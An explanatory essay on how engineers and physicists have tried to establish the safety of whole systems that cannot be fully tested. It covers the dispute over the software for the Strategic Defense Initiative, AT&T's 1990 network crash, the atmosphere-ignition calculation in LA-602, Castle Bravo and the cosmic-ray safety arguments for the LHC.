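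David Parnas, whose 1972 paper explained how to divide software into modules, sat on the panel that advised SDI on these computers. The panel paid its members 1,000 dollars a day. Parnas resigned on 28 June 1985 and sent eight short essays with his letter. *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible* (Mohr, 1985) reports that he left after attending the first meeting and thinking the problem over. He told the Los Angeles Times (*Doubting Consultant Quits ‘Star Wars’ Panel*) that he would stake his professional reputation on the programme's failure.

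Parnas had not opposed military work before. In the essays published as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985), he cites more than 20 years of research on software, including over eight on programs for military aircraft. He claimed to know how large military programs fail and how programmers eventually make them reliable, and he argued that SDI ruled out those methods. His concern came from experience with similar systems, so it did not depend on how much of SDI he could see. He did not claim to see the whole of it, and nobody could have, because work on a design had only just begun.

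### Why software surprises its makers

A steel beam that carries 1 percent more weight bends about 1 percent more. Engineers can describe beams, and most other things they have traditionally built, with continuous functions, in which a small change in input causes a small change in output. So they can test a beam at a few loads within its normal range and trust it at the loads in between.

Software can work for one input and fail for another that is almost identical. Suppose a program discards any radar reading above 8,000 metres per second because its author assumed such readings were errors. It would track a missile moving at 7,999 metres per second but lose one moving at 8,001. Tests at 5,000 and 7,000 would not reveal the problem.

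Programmers also cannot test every case, because each extra yes-or-no condition doubles the number of combinations. A machine running 1,000 tests a second could test every combination of 30 conditions in 12 days, but 60 conditions would take about 37 million years. Computer chips also have vast numbers of states, but engineers build them largely from copies of small circuits that can each be tested completely. Programs contain little repetition of this kind. Parnas wrote that even a program divided well into modules produces surprises, because nobody can fully grasp all the conditions that arise when the modules interact.

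Programmers work by trial and error, spending at least as much time testing and correcting a program as writing it. Companies release the program once the rate of new errors has fallen far enough, and programmers keep correcting it during use. Parnas describes programmers travelling by helicopter to Navy ships to repair software, and notes on debugging written on the walls of trucks that carried computers in Vietnam.

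From the late 1970s, Parnas also led a Navy project that rewrote an aircraft's software using the best academic methods. The Navy expected it to take two to four years, but it was still going on in 1985. The methods reduced errors but did not eliminate them or the need for tests. They also worked best when engineers had built something similar, and nobody had built anything like SDI. Without that experience, engineers did not know which design decisions to hide in which module.

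### Six features of the battle-management software

Parnas listed six features of the program that would run the battle.

| Feature | Why it worried Parnas |
|---|---|
| Nobody can be sure in advance how enemy missiles and decoys will behave | Programmers have to make assumptions about them, and the enemy can change the facts on the day |
| The enemy may destroy or jam parts of the network | Known ways of coping with breakdowns need failures to be rare, independent and predictable from experience |
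| Nobody can test the system realistically before it is needed | No large program had ever entered service without extensive realistic tests |
| The war would be too short for repairs | Programs become reliable through repairs made during use |
| The computers must meet strict deadlines with an unknown amount of work | Engineers cannot plan for the worst case if they do not know what it is |
| Many sensors and weapons would have software of their own, and people would keep changing it | Difficulty grows with a system's size, its interfaces and the number of parts that can change separately |

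The lack of a realistic test was the most serious difficulty, because testing could have reduced the others. If engineers could stage a realistic attack every month, they would find out that a deadline was too tight or that two sensors disagreed, and they could correct the program before the next test. Parnas told the Los Angeles Times that the lack of realistic testing was the central problem, and it was the whole argument of his later conference paper, *Why We Would Never Trust the SDI Software* (Parnas, 1986).

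Kevin Bowyer, a computer scientist who turned the dispute into a course, thinks the first feature might be enough by itself. He writes in *“Star Wars” Revisited* (Bowyer, 2002) that if programmers do not know what the software has to do, they cannot know whether they have written the right program. The two problems are connected, since a mock attack is realistic only if its designers know how the enemy would attack.

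Parnas's argument shows that nobody would have good grounds to rely on the software. As he told Mohr, "we wouldn't trust the system if we did build it". This is a weaker claim than that the software would fail, but it was enough to show that Reagan's goal of making nuclear missiles obsolete would not be met. A government that did not trust its defence would keep its missiles as a deterrent. Parnas also predicted to reporters that the research itself would fail, which this argument does not support.

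### The Eastport report

The rest of the panel, chaired by Danny Cohen, published its report in December 1985. It accepted much of what Parnas had said, agreeing that software of this size would contain errors, that nobody could run a full-scale test short of a war, and that neither artificial intelligence nor mathematical proof would be sufficient alone. The panel also rejected the designs contractors had shown it. The contractors had chosen the sensors and weapons first and treated the software as something to add later, at less than 5 percent of the total cost.

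The panel nevertheless concluded that the technology needed for the software could be developed within several years, provided that designers shaped the rest of the system to suit the software. It wanted them to give up one master record of every object in the sky and have neighbouring satellites form battle groups instead. Satellites in a group would exchange detailed measurements perhaps every hundredth of a second and choose their own targets. They would send only summaries to higher levels, which might update their picture every second or so. Signals travel so much faster than missiles that the higher levels could wait that long. People would keep control over permission to fire.

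Such a system wastes ammunition, because two weapons may shoot at the same missile. The panel's early simulations suggested that the system would need only about 20 percent more shots than a perfectly coordinated one, or 1,200 instead of 1,000. That figure must depend heavily on how the weapons choose their targets. If ten weapons each picked one of ten missiles at random, they would shoot at only 6.5 different missiles on average. But if the simulations were roughly right, designers could make the program much simpler by adding some extra hardware.

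They could also test such a system in pieces. The panel compared it with America's nuclear missiles, which nobody had tested all at once either. If 16 of 20 test missiles hit their targets, planners expect about 80 percent of such missiles to work in a war, because a fault in one does not normally cause a fault in another. Similarly, engineers could test one battle group and infer how the whole defence would perform.

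This is the best reply to Parnas, but it works only if the battle groups fail independently, as a reactor's barriers must. If they do, and each of 100 groups has a 10 percent chance of failing in an attack, the chance of losing more than 20 is about 1 in 1,000. But if all 100 run the same program, a new decoy that fools it could defeat them all at once. The panel proposed having different companies write different programs for the same task, though it wanted research into whether separate teams tend to make the same mistakes. It also admitted that some coordination across many groups would still be necessary. Preventing too many warheads from reaching one area, for example, would require a view of many groups' targets, and engineers would have to rely on simulations to test the coordination software.

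The two sides were also judging the system by different standards. Parnas held it to Reagan's promise. The Eastport Study Group expected early versions to stop enough warheads to make Soviet planners unsure that an attack would succeed. If the defence stopped 90 percent of 10,000 warheads, the other 1,000 could still ruin the country, but the attackers could not have counted on hitting any particular target. Two members of the panel, Cohen and Seitz, replied to critics in *Star Wars Software* (1986) that the panel had dealt only with technical and management questions and had not proposed any national policy.

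Bowyer sums up a 1985 debate between the two sides at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology as "We can't test it" against "We can build it", and thinks Parnas won. That summary may be fair to the speakers, but the panel's report describes how engineers could test the system. The report's weakness is that it assumes the parts will fail separately. Charles Seitz, who argued in the debate that the software was feasible, had told the Los Angeles Times that summer that he was not convinced either way.

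### McCarthy's draft reply

John McCarthy, a Stanford professor and one of the founders of AI research, thought Parnas and his allies were claiming far too much. His computer files include a draft reply, *Computing for SDI* (McCarthy, 1985), dated 28 July, with suggestions from the physicist Robert Jastrow. The draft contains alternative wordings and notes on what to delete, so it is weaker evidence of his considered view than a published article.

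According to the draft, no law of computer science rules out making a program reliable without testing it in wartime conditions. This is true, but Parnas argued mainly from experience and the lack of such tests, not from a theorem. The point works better against some other critics. In his *Statement on SDI* (August 1985), McCarthy quotes one of them, Anthony Ralston, who saw no prospect of anyone writing 10 million correct lines of code in the foreseeable future.

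McCarthy also objected that the requirements were still unknown. Researchers had not yet chosen the sensors and weapons, so nobody could say how long or difficult the program would be. This uncertainty is a good reason to distrust any exact estimate of the program's length, but it also supports one of Parnas's premises. McCarthy expected engineers to learn the requirements as the hardware took shape, whereas Parnas thought that the most important ones depended on the enemy and would remain unknown until the battle.

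The draft recommends two substitutes for a real war. Programmers could prove parts of the program correct and have computers check the proofs, and they could test the program in simulated battles more demanding than any real attack. James Offutt, an official in the SDI office, also told Mohr that simulation would make realistic testing possible. Simulation is a good way to find out whether computers can cope with a heavy load or the loss of half their satellites, but a simulated attack contains only what people put into it. The Eastport panel thought that simulation could replace most, but not all, traditional testing, and wanted special teams to invent attacks that the designers had not considered.

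McCarthy's harshest charge was that the critics were "speaking beyond their competence" to help the campaign against SDI. The charge fits Parnas badly, since he had spent years on software of this kind and was working for the Navy when he resigned. His later politics might seem to support it, because he said in a 1987 interview, *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors*, that he no longer wanted contracts with the US military, which he did not consider a force for security. But political motives would not have made his argument wrong. Parnas questioned his opponents' motives too, pointing out that everyone on the panel stood to profit if the programme continued.

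In notes for another *Statement on SDI* (December 1985), McCarthy made the more useful suggestion of surveying earlier large systems to find what share of their failures, delays and extra costs came from software. He had the impression from newspapers that hardware caused most of them, which would mean managers had room to spend more on software. He noted that neither side seemed to have done such a survey.

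McCarthy's one example of success was the program AT&T used when it introduced electronic switching for American telephone calls. The July draft describes it as about 10 million instructions long and more complex in structure than SDI's would be. It had worked when AT&T turned it on, "although it had never been tested end-to-end". Three days later, in a letter with the addressee's name left blank, McCarthy (1985) gave its length as 50 million lines and said it had 14,000 connections between its nodes, compared with an estimated 4,500 for SDI. The fivefold change in length in three days suggests that he had not looked closely at the program.

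Still, the telephone example shows that engineers can put a huge system into service without first testing all of it together. But the telephone engineers had advantages that SDI's engineers would lack. Customers make millions of calls every day, so most errors soon show up, and callers are not trying to defeat the network.

### The telephone failure of 15 January 1990

By 1990 AT&T's long-distance network handled more than 115 million calls a day through 114 large computerised switches. The switches set up calls by exchanging messages over a separate signalling network. In mid-December 1989, AT&T installed new software in all 114 so that they could reach a backup signalling network more quickly if the main one had problems. It had tested the software rigorously in laboratories, according to the company's account, which Kemp (1990) posted online as *AT&T Crash Statement*. The network began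 to fail a month later, on a Monday afternoon.

1. A switch in New York had a minor hardware fault. It stopped taking new calls for four to six seconds while it reset itself, and told the switches connected to it, which recorded that it was out of service.
2. The New York switch recovered and started sending calls again. When the first call message reached another switch, that switch began to change its record to show that New York was back.
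3. A second message from New York arrived less than a hundredth of a second after the first. Because of an error in the new software, the receiving switch damaged some of its own data.
4. The processor that handled signalling in that switch shut down to restart. Its backup took over, but another closely spaced pair of messages knocked out the backup too, which cut the switch off from the signalling network.
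5. When that switch recovered, it sent out the calls that had been waiting, and these disrupted other switches in the same way.

In a student paper, *All Circuits are Busy Now*, Burke (1995) traces the error to a single line containing the instruction "break", which in the programming language C makes the computer leave the block of code it is working through. The programmer had put it in a small inner block, but by the rules of C it applied to the larger block that handled the whole message. So when a second message came too soon, the program skipped the steps that would have processed it and worked out where in memory its data belonged. It then carried on as if it had done them, and wrote over something else in memory.

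Whether such a failure spreads or dies out depends on how many other switches each recovery knocks out. Suppose a recovering switch sends calls to 100 others. If it has a 2 percent chance of knocking out each of them, it knocks out two on average and the failure spreads. If the chance is 0.5 percent, it knocks out an average of one switch for every two recoveries and the failure dies out. AT&T's usual remedies did not work. Its engineers finally stabilised the network at 11.30 at night by suspending the signalling traffic on the backup links, which left the processors with fewer messages to handle. Over the previous nine hours, almost half the calls people made through AT&T had failed.

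The failure does not refute the claims in McCarthy's draft about the original program, because an update more than four years later introduced the error. It also does not show that large programs are generally unreliable. If the network had only this one such failure in five years, it worked normally for 99.98 percent of that time. Burke considers the crash notable partly because it was so rare.

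But it does count against using the telephone network as proof that engineers can do without a realistic test. Laboratory tests and a month of real calls, including the Christmas rush, had not revealed the error, which appeared on a Monday with fewer calls than usual. A long record of success was little help once AT&T had changed the software. Engineers needed a couple of weeks to reproduce the problem exactly, according to *Crashing The System*. AT&T could survive an afternoon of disrupted service and put the old software back the next day, but a missile attack might have been over in 30 minutes.

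The crash also shows the weak point in the Eastport panel's plan. An engineer who tested one switch alone could have found nothing wrong, because the error did harm only when a neighbouring switch had just recovered and was sending messages in quick succession. All the switches and their backup processors ran the same faulty program, so they were less independent than they looked. The network's ability to repair itself, which was supposed to contain faults, spread this one. The panel had, however, recommended using different programs in different places. If AT&T had done so, some of its switches would probably have kept working.

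### From Star Wars to Golden Dome

The United States never built the defence that Reagan described, so neither side's prediction could be tested in use. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, found a significant probability that a software problem would make such a system fail catastrophically. The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* reports and disputes this finding.

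Designers moved in the direction the panel had wanted. By 1990 they had adopted Brilliant Pebbles, a plan to put large numbers of small interceptors in orbit, each able to find and hit a missile largely by itself. The SDI office's *1990 Report to Congress on the Strategic Defense Initiative* called the idea one of its biggest breakthroughs and said that two groups of outside advisers had found no technical "showstoppers". In 1993 a new government ended SDI and turned to defence against smaller attacks.

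Progress on interceptors was slow. Bowyer quotes a survey that counted 20 attempts over about 15 years to destroy a target by hitting it, and six succeeded. None of the targets used decoys or manoeuvres to escape, and none of the tests used a real battle-management system. By then, planners were planning for a handful of warheads instead of thousands, which Bowyer thinks made the task look more feasible because engineers could provide plenty of spare capacity. At the success rate in those tests, ten independent shots at one warhead would all miss about 3 percent of the time. Firing ten interceptors at each warhead would take 50 interceptors for five warheads and 100,000 for 10,000.

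The current plan, Golden Dome, again includes interceptors in orbit, and Airforce Technology's *Sensor to shooter* (2026) traces the plan back to Brilliant Pebbles. Software is again a central concern, and the first large tests concentrated on it and on the links between sensors and weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026). Such tests can reveal failures in how the parts interact, but like SDI's simulations, they cannot include an enemy's surprises.

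In September General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, said that its command and control could be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and become more automated as the threat grew. Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026), in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, point out that nobody will have time to approve each shot. They support Golden Dome but think people have said too little about its hardest problem, which is how the system will decide within seconds which interceptor should take which missile. Military leaders want AI to help, according to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making*. Parnas distrusted the AI of 1985 because programmers kept adding rules for cases that the old rules did not cover, which made the programs hard to predict. Most of today's AI learns from data instead, so engineers have to judge its predictability afresh.

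Testing can replace an overall view only if someone runs the tests and reports the results honestly. In *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon*, Albon (2025) cites sources who said Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to shut the Pentagon's test office partly because it planned to oversee Golden Dome's tests. If the sources are right, an engineer on the project has less reason to assume somebody else is checking how the parts work together.

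### What a proof covers

A proof can settle cases that no test will reach. Suppose a function has to return the larger of two numbers. Its specification says that the result must equal one of the two and be no smaller than the other. A tester could try a million pairs and still miss one that fails, but a proof covers every pair.

In 1985 Parnas thought that proving programs correct was of little use for the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). The proofs he had seen dealt with programs of well under 500 lines that did well-defined mathematical tasks. He knew of only one attempt to prove that a program would still give the right answer after a hardware failure, and it relied on very unrealistic assumptions. He also warned that long proofs are unreliable if only their author reads them.

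Computers have since removed much of the difficulty. In a machine-checked proof, a small program called a proof checker confirms every step, so people do not have to read it all. In 2009, after years of work, researchers in Australia completed such a proof for seL4, an operating-system core of about 8,700 lines of C. By 2026 AI systems could write long machine-checked proofs in mathematics within days, so human labour should limit proofs about software much less than it used to. The battle-management program that SDI's planners expected would have been roughly a thousand times as long as seL4, but length alone is no longer a convincing reason to call a proof impossible.

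A proof can catch errors like AT&T's. Engineers knew they wanted a switch that never damages its own data, however quickly messages arrive. Anyone trying to prove that the new software met this requirement would have failed at the misplaced "break". If AT&T had proved this property for every switch, the proof would have replaced an overall view for that property, because an engineer could have relied on it without knowing how the other switches worked.

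But a proof shows only that a program meets its specification. Parnas wrote that SDI had no specification to prove anything against, and that if somebody wrote one, it might be wrong or incomplete. A specification might require the program to attack every object that cools at the rate of a real warhead and ignore the rest. A machine could check a proof that the program does exactly this. If the enemy then wrapped its warheads in something that made them cool like decoys, the program would ignore them and still meet its specification.

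McCarthy was aware of part of this problem. He wrote in his draft that a proof would need a model of the battle, and that the programs would have to adapt when the model was inaccurate. Programs can adapt much more easily to an error of degree, such as a missile that flies 10 percent faster than expected, than to an enemy action that the model leaves out.

A later dispute over missile-defence software raised the same question. Nira Schwartz, an engineer, alleged that the contractor TRW knew its program for telling warheads from decoys worked far worse than the company had told the government. One Pentagon investigator agreed. But according to Bowyer, a team that looked into the allegations found that the programs were well designed and worked properly, provided the Pentagon was right about which warheads and decoys an enemy would use. A machine-checked proof might have settled whether the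 programs did what TRW had designed them to do, but it could not have established whether the Pentagon's assumptions about the enemy were correct.

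## How worries about a whole system have been settled: nuclear tests and particle colliders

Physicists have at least twice had to decide whether an experiment might destroy the world. During the Second World War, they asked whether an atomic bomb could set the atmosphere on fire. From 1999 onwards, they had to answer fears that a particle collider might create something that would consume the Earth. They could not safely settle either question by running the experiment, because a bad result would kill everyone, so they relied on arguments. People still disagree about how strong such an argument has to be to settle a worry.

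### Could a bomb ignite the air?

At a meeting in Berkeley, California, in 1942, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb would heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse. The energy released would heat the neighbouring air, and the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. Wiescher and Langanke (2024) recount in *Manhattan Project astrophysics* that J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would direct the design of the bomb, discussed the problem with Arthur Compton, another leader of the project, at Compton's holiday home in Michigan. They concluded that they needed more experiments to be sure.

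Hans Bethe, who led the theorists at the Los Alamos laboratory, was much less worried. He found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculations and later said, "I didn't believe it from the first minute", according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*. Compton later spoke of a chance of "three in one million", according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. About 2.3 billion people were alive at the time, so a risk of that size amounts to an average of about 7,000 deaths. But nobody had yet measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so it is hard to see how anyone could have calculated such a precise probability.

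Before the first test, Trinity, in July 1945, the physicists had Bethe's estimates that the bomb would not produce the temperature or pressure needed to ignite the air. Some of them treated the matter as a joke. Enrico Fermi took bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire, Bethe recalls in Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. The best-known calculation, report LA-602 by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller, dates from August 1946, a year after the test. It probably resembles the wartime reasoning, but it does not record what the physicists knew when they set off the bomb.

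### The energy balance in LA-602

A fire spreads only if each newly heated piece of material gains more energy than it loses. Damp wood may burn while someone holds a torch to it, then go out when they take the torch away. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller asked whether a reaction in air heated by a nuclear bomb would die out in the same way.

Air gains energy when two nitrogen nuclei fuse and then break up into a magnesium nucleus and a helium nucleus. These fly apart at high speed, hit other nuclei and help keep the air hot. But the hot nuclei also heat the electrons around them, and hot electrons give off X-rays, which pass through the air and carry energy out of the hot region.

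Because the fusion rate was unknown, the physicists exaggerated it. In one version of the calculation, they assumed that nitrogen nuclei would react every time they touched, and that each reaction would release as much energy as possible. Even then, the air would lose energy faster than it gained it at every temperature. The ratio of losses to gains, which they called the "safety factor", fell as the temperature rose, reaching about 1.6 at a little over 100 billion degrees. At that point, fusion would replace only about 62% of the energy the air lost, so the air would cool and the reaction would die out.

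No bomb could come close to producing those conditions. The physicists considered a ball of air roughly 100 metres across, because the fusion products would escape from a smaller one before giving up their energy. To heat that much air to 100 billion degrees, a bomb would have to split more than a million kilograms of uranium or plutonium. The Trinity bomb split about one kilogram. Wiescher and Langanke write that nuclear explosions heat the air to only a few million degrees.

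For this argument, the physicists needed only to understand the air and know the most energy a bomb could put into it. The calculation covers any source of heat, so someone who knew nothing about the bomb's explosives or plutonium core could check it.

LA-602 still left some room for doubt. It ended with a distant possibility that the air might burn in some less simple way, and it called for more work because the argument was complicated and lacked experimental support. Part of its reassurance also applied only to the bombs then under consideration, and Teller was already planning much larger ones. The hydrogen bombs of the 1950s released up to a thousand times as much energy as Trinity, so physicists had to look at the question again.

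In the early 1950s, Alexander Zucker and Harry Reynolds measured the missing fusion rate at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Zucker built a particle accelerator more than five feet across inside a magnet left over from wartime uranium production. According to an account by Y-12, the plant where he worked, the measured rate was too low to make ignition a credible threat. The account says Zucker was asked to investigate that threat, but Wiescher and Langanke write that he recalled nobody directly telling the experimenters why the data mattered. If so, Zucker saw only a small part of the problem and still supplied the number that others needed to settle a worry about the whole atmosphere.

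In 1979, physicists at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory worked out what it would take to ignite the oceans. They found that seawater would need 20 times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as it contains, and that igniting it would then take a bomb of 20 million megatons. The largest bomb ever exploded released 50 megatons. A calculation like this is more useful than a bare assurance of safety because it shows how wrong the physicists would have to be for the danger to be real.

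### Castle Bravo

Less than eight years after LA-602, Los Alamos badly underestimated the yield of one of its own bombs. On 1 March 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, in a test called Castle Bravo. The bomb's designers expected a yield of 6 to 7 megatons, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, but the actual yield was 15 megatons.

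The usual explanation involves the bomb's fuel, which contained two forms of lithium, lithium-6 and lithium-7. When a neutron hits lithium-6, it produces tritium, which fuses easily. The designers supposedly overlooked that fast neutrons also make tritium from lithium-7. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008), a paper about mistakes in risk estimates, repeats this explanation and attributes most of the explosion's energy to lithium-7.

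Bates and Chadwick (2024), two scientists at Los Alamos, call the explanation false in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*. They understand why people believed it, since physicists knew little about lithium-7 before the test, and their estimate of how readily it makes tritium rose more than sixfold between March and July 1954. But when Bates and Chadwick's team simulated the explosion with modern programs, lithium-7 made no large difference to the yield. A colleague at Livermore got similar results with that laboratory's programs. Bates and Chadwick suspect another error, perhaps in the equations for how materials behave under extreme pressure, and think nobody may ever fully understand the cause.

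So the designers misjudged the yield, and for decades afterward people at their own laboratory were wrong about the reason. An explanation that sounds convincing after a surprise does not prove that engineers have found the fault, much less that their next prediction will be better.

The safety planners had allowed for an error of this size. *Castle Bravo Fifty Years of Legend and Lore* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013) reports that the designers sent the planners an upper limit of about 15 megatons in February 1954, describing it as "not expected". The planners' policy was to protect equipment against the most likely yield and people against the highest possible one. William Ogle, who led the scientific group, had asked for aircraft to stay far enough away to be safe from an even bigger explosion, which may have saved their crews.

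The planners did much worse at predicting the fallout. They expected the dangerous part to land in a wedge-shaped area, which their rules required to be free of inhabited islands. Instead, it exposed about 665 islanders to too much radiation and contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died. Kunkle and Ristvet argue that fallout would have reached the islands even if the yield had been as predicted, because a later 7-megaton test produced a cloud of nearly the same height and width.

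Bravo's position also made the fallout worse, because exploding on a coral reef added heavy debris to the cloud, and this fell back to the surface quickly. The winds at important heights were about 10 degrees off the forecast, in the wrong direction. Such forecasts are normally off by about that much, so a plan that depended on greater accuracy gave the islanders too little protection. Kunkle worked at Los Alamos and Ristvet at a US defence agency, so they may have been inclined to defend the designers, but their account still leaves the government responsible, because it moves the blame from the bomb's yield to the planning of the test.

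The LA-602 calculation was better protected against error than the yield prediction. Designers predicting a yield have to get many reactions and materials approximately right, and mistakes can push the answer either way. To rule out a burning atmosphere, physicists only had to show that fusion could not release energy as fast as the air lost it, and they could exaggerate the fusion rate to be safe. This was important because if they had underestimated fusion by a factor of two, the lowest safety factor would have been 0.8 instead of 1.6, and air at 100 billion degrees could have kept burning. A safety margin is reassuring only if it is larger than the errors that experts in the field are known to make.

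### The cosmic-ray argument

In 1999, people began to worry about the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a machine on Long Island, New York, that smashes atomic nuclei together. Some feared that it would create black holes, according to *The Black Hole Case* (2009). Others were more concerned about strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter containing particles called strange quarks. If strangelets exist, are stable and have a negative charge, one might attract and convert ordinary nuclei, growing until it had converted the whole Earth.

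The same fears arose about the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a more powerful machine at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) answered them mainly with evidence from cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space. When these hit the Earth, some produce collisions at least as energetic as the LHC's. The paper argues that if such collisions could destroy a planet, they would have done so long ago.

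The numbers are very large. An LHC proton meets another proton head-on, but a cosmic ray hits a target that is nearly at rest, so it needs about 14,000 times the energy of one LHC proton to produce an equally violent collision. On each square centimetre of the Earth, about 5 × 10<sup>−14</sup> cosmic rays of at least that energy arrive per second. The Earth's surface covers about 5 × 10<sup>18</sup> square centimetres, and the planet has existed for about 1.4 × 10<sup>17</sup> seconds. The number that have hit it so far is therefore about

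5 × 10<sup>−14</sup> × 5 × 10<sup>18</sup> × 1.4 × 10<sup>17</sup> ≈ 3.5 × 10<sup>22</sup>.

Each of the LHC's two largest detectors was due to record about 10<sup>17</sup> collisions over its lifetime. Cosmic rays striking the Earth have already produced the equivalent of the LHC's whole programme more than 100,000 times. The Sun's surface area is about 10,000 times the Earth's, so the equivalent has happened there about a billion times. If each programme had even a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying a star like the Sun, we would expect a million disasters by now.

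An engineer who works on the LHC's magnets can use the cosmic-ray argument without understanding the detectors, the software or most of the physics. Because the argument relies on evidence about the outcome, it also covers kinds of particle that nobody has thought of, as long as cosmic rays would produce them too. This makes it unusually good at answering worries that come from conscious unawareness. Engineers rarely have such a record, and there is no comparable natural experiment for AI.

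But the argument covers only what the collisions produce. In September 2008, days after the LHC started up, a faulty electrical connection between two magnets let tonnes of helium escape and damaged the machine so badly that it stayed shut for more than a year. Nobody could have predicted that failure from cosmic rays. The engineer was right not to worry that the collider would end the world, but she had good reason to worry about how her magnets were connected to other people's.

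### Slow-moving particles

When a cosmic ray hits the Earth, whatever it creates keeps moving forward at great speed, so a tiny black hole might pass through the planet and into space. The motions of two protons colliding head-on in the LHC largely cancel, so a black hole created there could emerge slowly enough to stay inside the Earth. The Earth's survival of cosmic rays would then show only that fast black holes are harmless.

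Ellis and colleagues expect any tiny black hole to vanish almost at once through Hawking radiation. Nobody has observed this radiation directly, so they also consider what would happen if the black holes didn't vanish. Most black holes from such collisions would carry an electric charge, which would make them stop inside the Earth or the Sun. Billions would have collected there by now without doing any visible harm.

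That leaves black holes that are stable and electrically neutral. These might pass through the Earth and the Sun, but they could not escape from extremely dense stars, such as white dwarfs and neutron stars. Cosmic rays hit these stars too. If the collisions made black holes that could destroy the Earth quickly, the same black holes would have destroyed the dense stars long before they reached the ages astronomers observe. If the black holes grew too slowly to destroy the stars, they would also take billions of years to harm the Earth.

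The evidence on strangelets comes partly from the Moon, which has no atmosphere, so cosmic rays strike heavy nuclei on its surface directly. But fast strangelets might break up inside the Moon before doing damage, so physicists had to assume something about their speed. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* therefore also uses collisions between cosmic rays in space, where any strangelets produced would drift into clouds of gas and end up in new stars. Ellis and his co-authors add that RHIC's results made strangelets less likely at the LHC, and they compare making one in such hot collisions to making an ice cube in a furnace.

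Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom raised a more philosophical objection in 2005. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so we would see the Earth intact whether such disasters are impossible or we have been lucky. They corrected for this by considering when the Earth formed. If disasters were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, because few planets would last long enough to produce observers later. They put the risk from accelerators below 10<sup>−12</sup> per year. The objection also applies less to the survival of distant white dwarfs, because people could be alive to see one explode.

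### When the safety argument may be wrong

RHIC had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom found this gap in its safety case. Ord and colleagues use the episode to argue that when experts calculate the probability of a disaster, they assume their argument is sound, though it may contain a mistake.

Let *X* mean that the catastrophe happens and *A* that the safety argument is sound. The probability of a catastrophe is then

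P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*).

The first part is the risk if the argument is sound, multiplied by the chance that it is. The second part is the risk if it is flawed, multiplied by the chance of a flaw. Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed and, if it is, a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. The total is

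10<sup>−9</sup> × 0.999 + 10<sup>−3</sup> × 10<sup>−3</sup> ≈ 10<sup>−6</sup>,

or about one in a million. This is 1,000 times the figure in the report, a much bigger correction than the factors of up to 10 suggested by the records of rockets and reactors. Nearly all the risk comes from the possibility of a mistake.

Ord and colleagues think a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is optimistic. They cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They also divide possible mistakes into three kinds. A theory can be inadequate, as when Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old without knowing that radioactivity heats it from within. A model can leave out something important even when the theory is right. The calculation can also be wrong, as when NASA lost a Mars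 spacecraft in 1999 because one team's software used imperial units while another team's used metric ones.

They chose Castle Bravo as their example of a bad model. If Bates and Chadwick are right, experts still got a serious prediction wrong, but nobody can be sure which kind of mistake they made.

The more steps an argument has, the more likely it is to contain an error. One estimate of the risk of a strangelet disaster at RHIC was below 2 in a billion per year, but the argument for it had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 percent, more than a million times the estimated risk.

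Ord and colleagues suppose that society would accept up to 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC. With 6.5 billion people alive, the chance of destroying the Earth would have to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the risk of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 percent. They did not think anyone had shown this, and concluded that the safety report should not be the final assessment of the LHC's safety.

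### Where the formula is weak

The total depends heavily on the risk if the argument is flawed, which is the number people know least about. The table shows how much the total changes with different figures.

| Calculated risk | Chance that the argument is flawed | Risk if it is flawed | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | About 1 in 500 million |
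| 1 in 10<sup>40</sup> | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 100 |

A critic can fairly say that the formula makes a guess look like a calculation. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what the third number should be for the LHC. They call their figures illustrative and say that anyone who uses a very low value should justify it.

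A flawed safety argument can still have a true conclusion, so in many cases there is good reason to assign a low probability to catastrophe even if the argument is flawed. Tegmark and Bostrom found a real mistake in the safety case for RHIC, but after correcting it they still found that the risk was tiny. Retraction rates indicate how often papers contain serious mistakes, and they come mostly from medicine, so they reveal little about how often a mistake in a physics argument hides a catastrophe.

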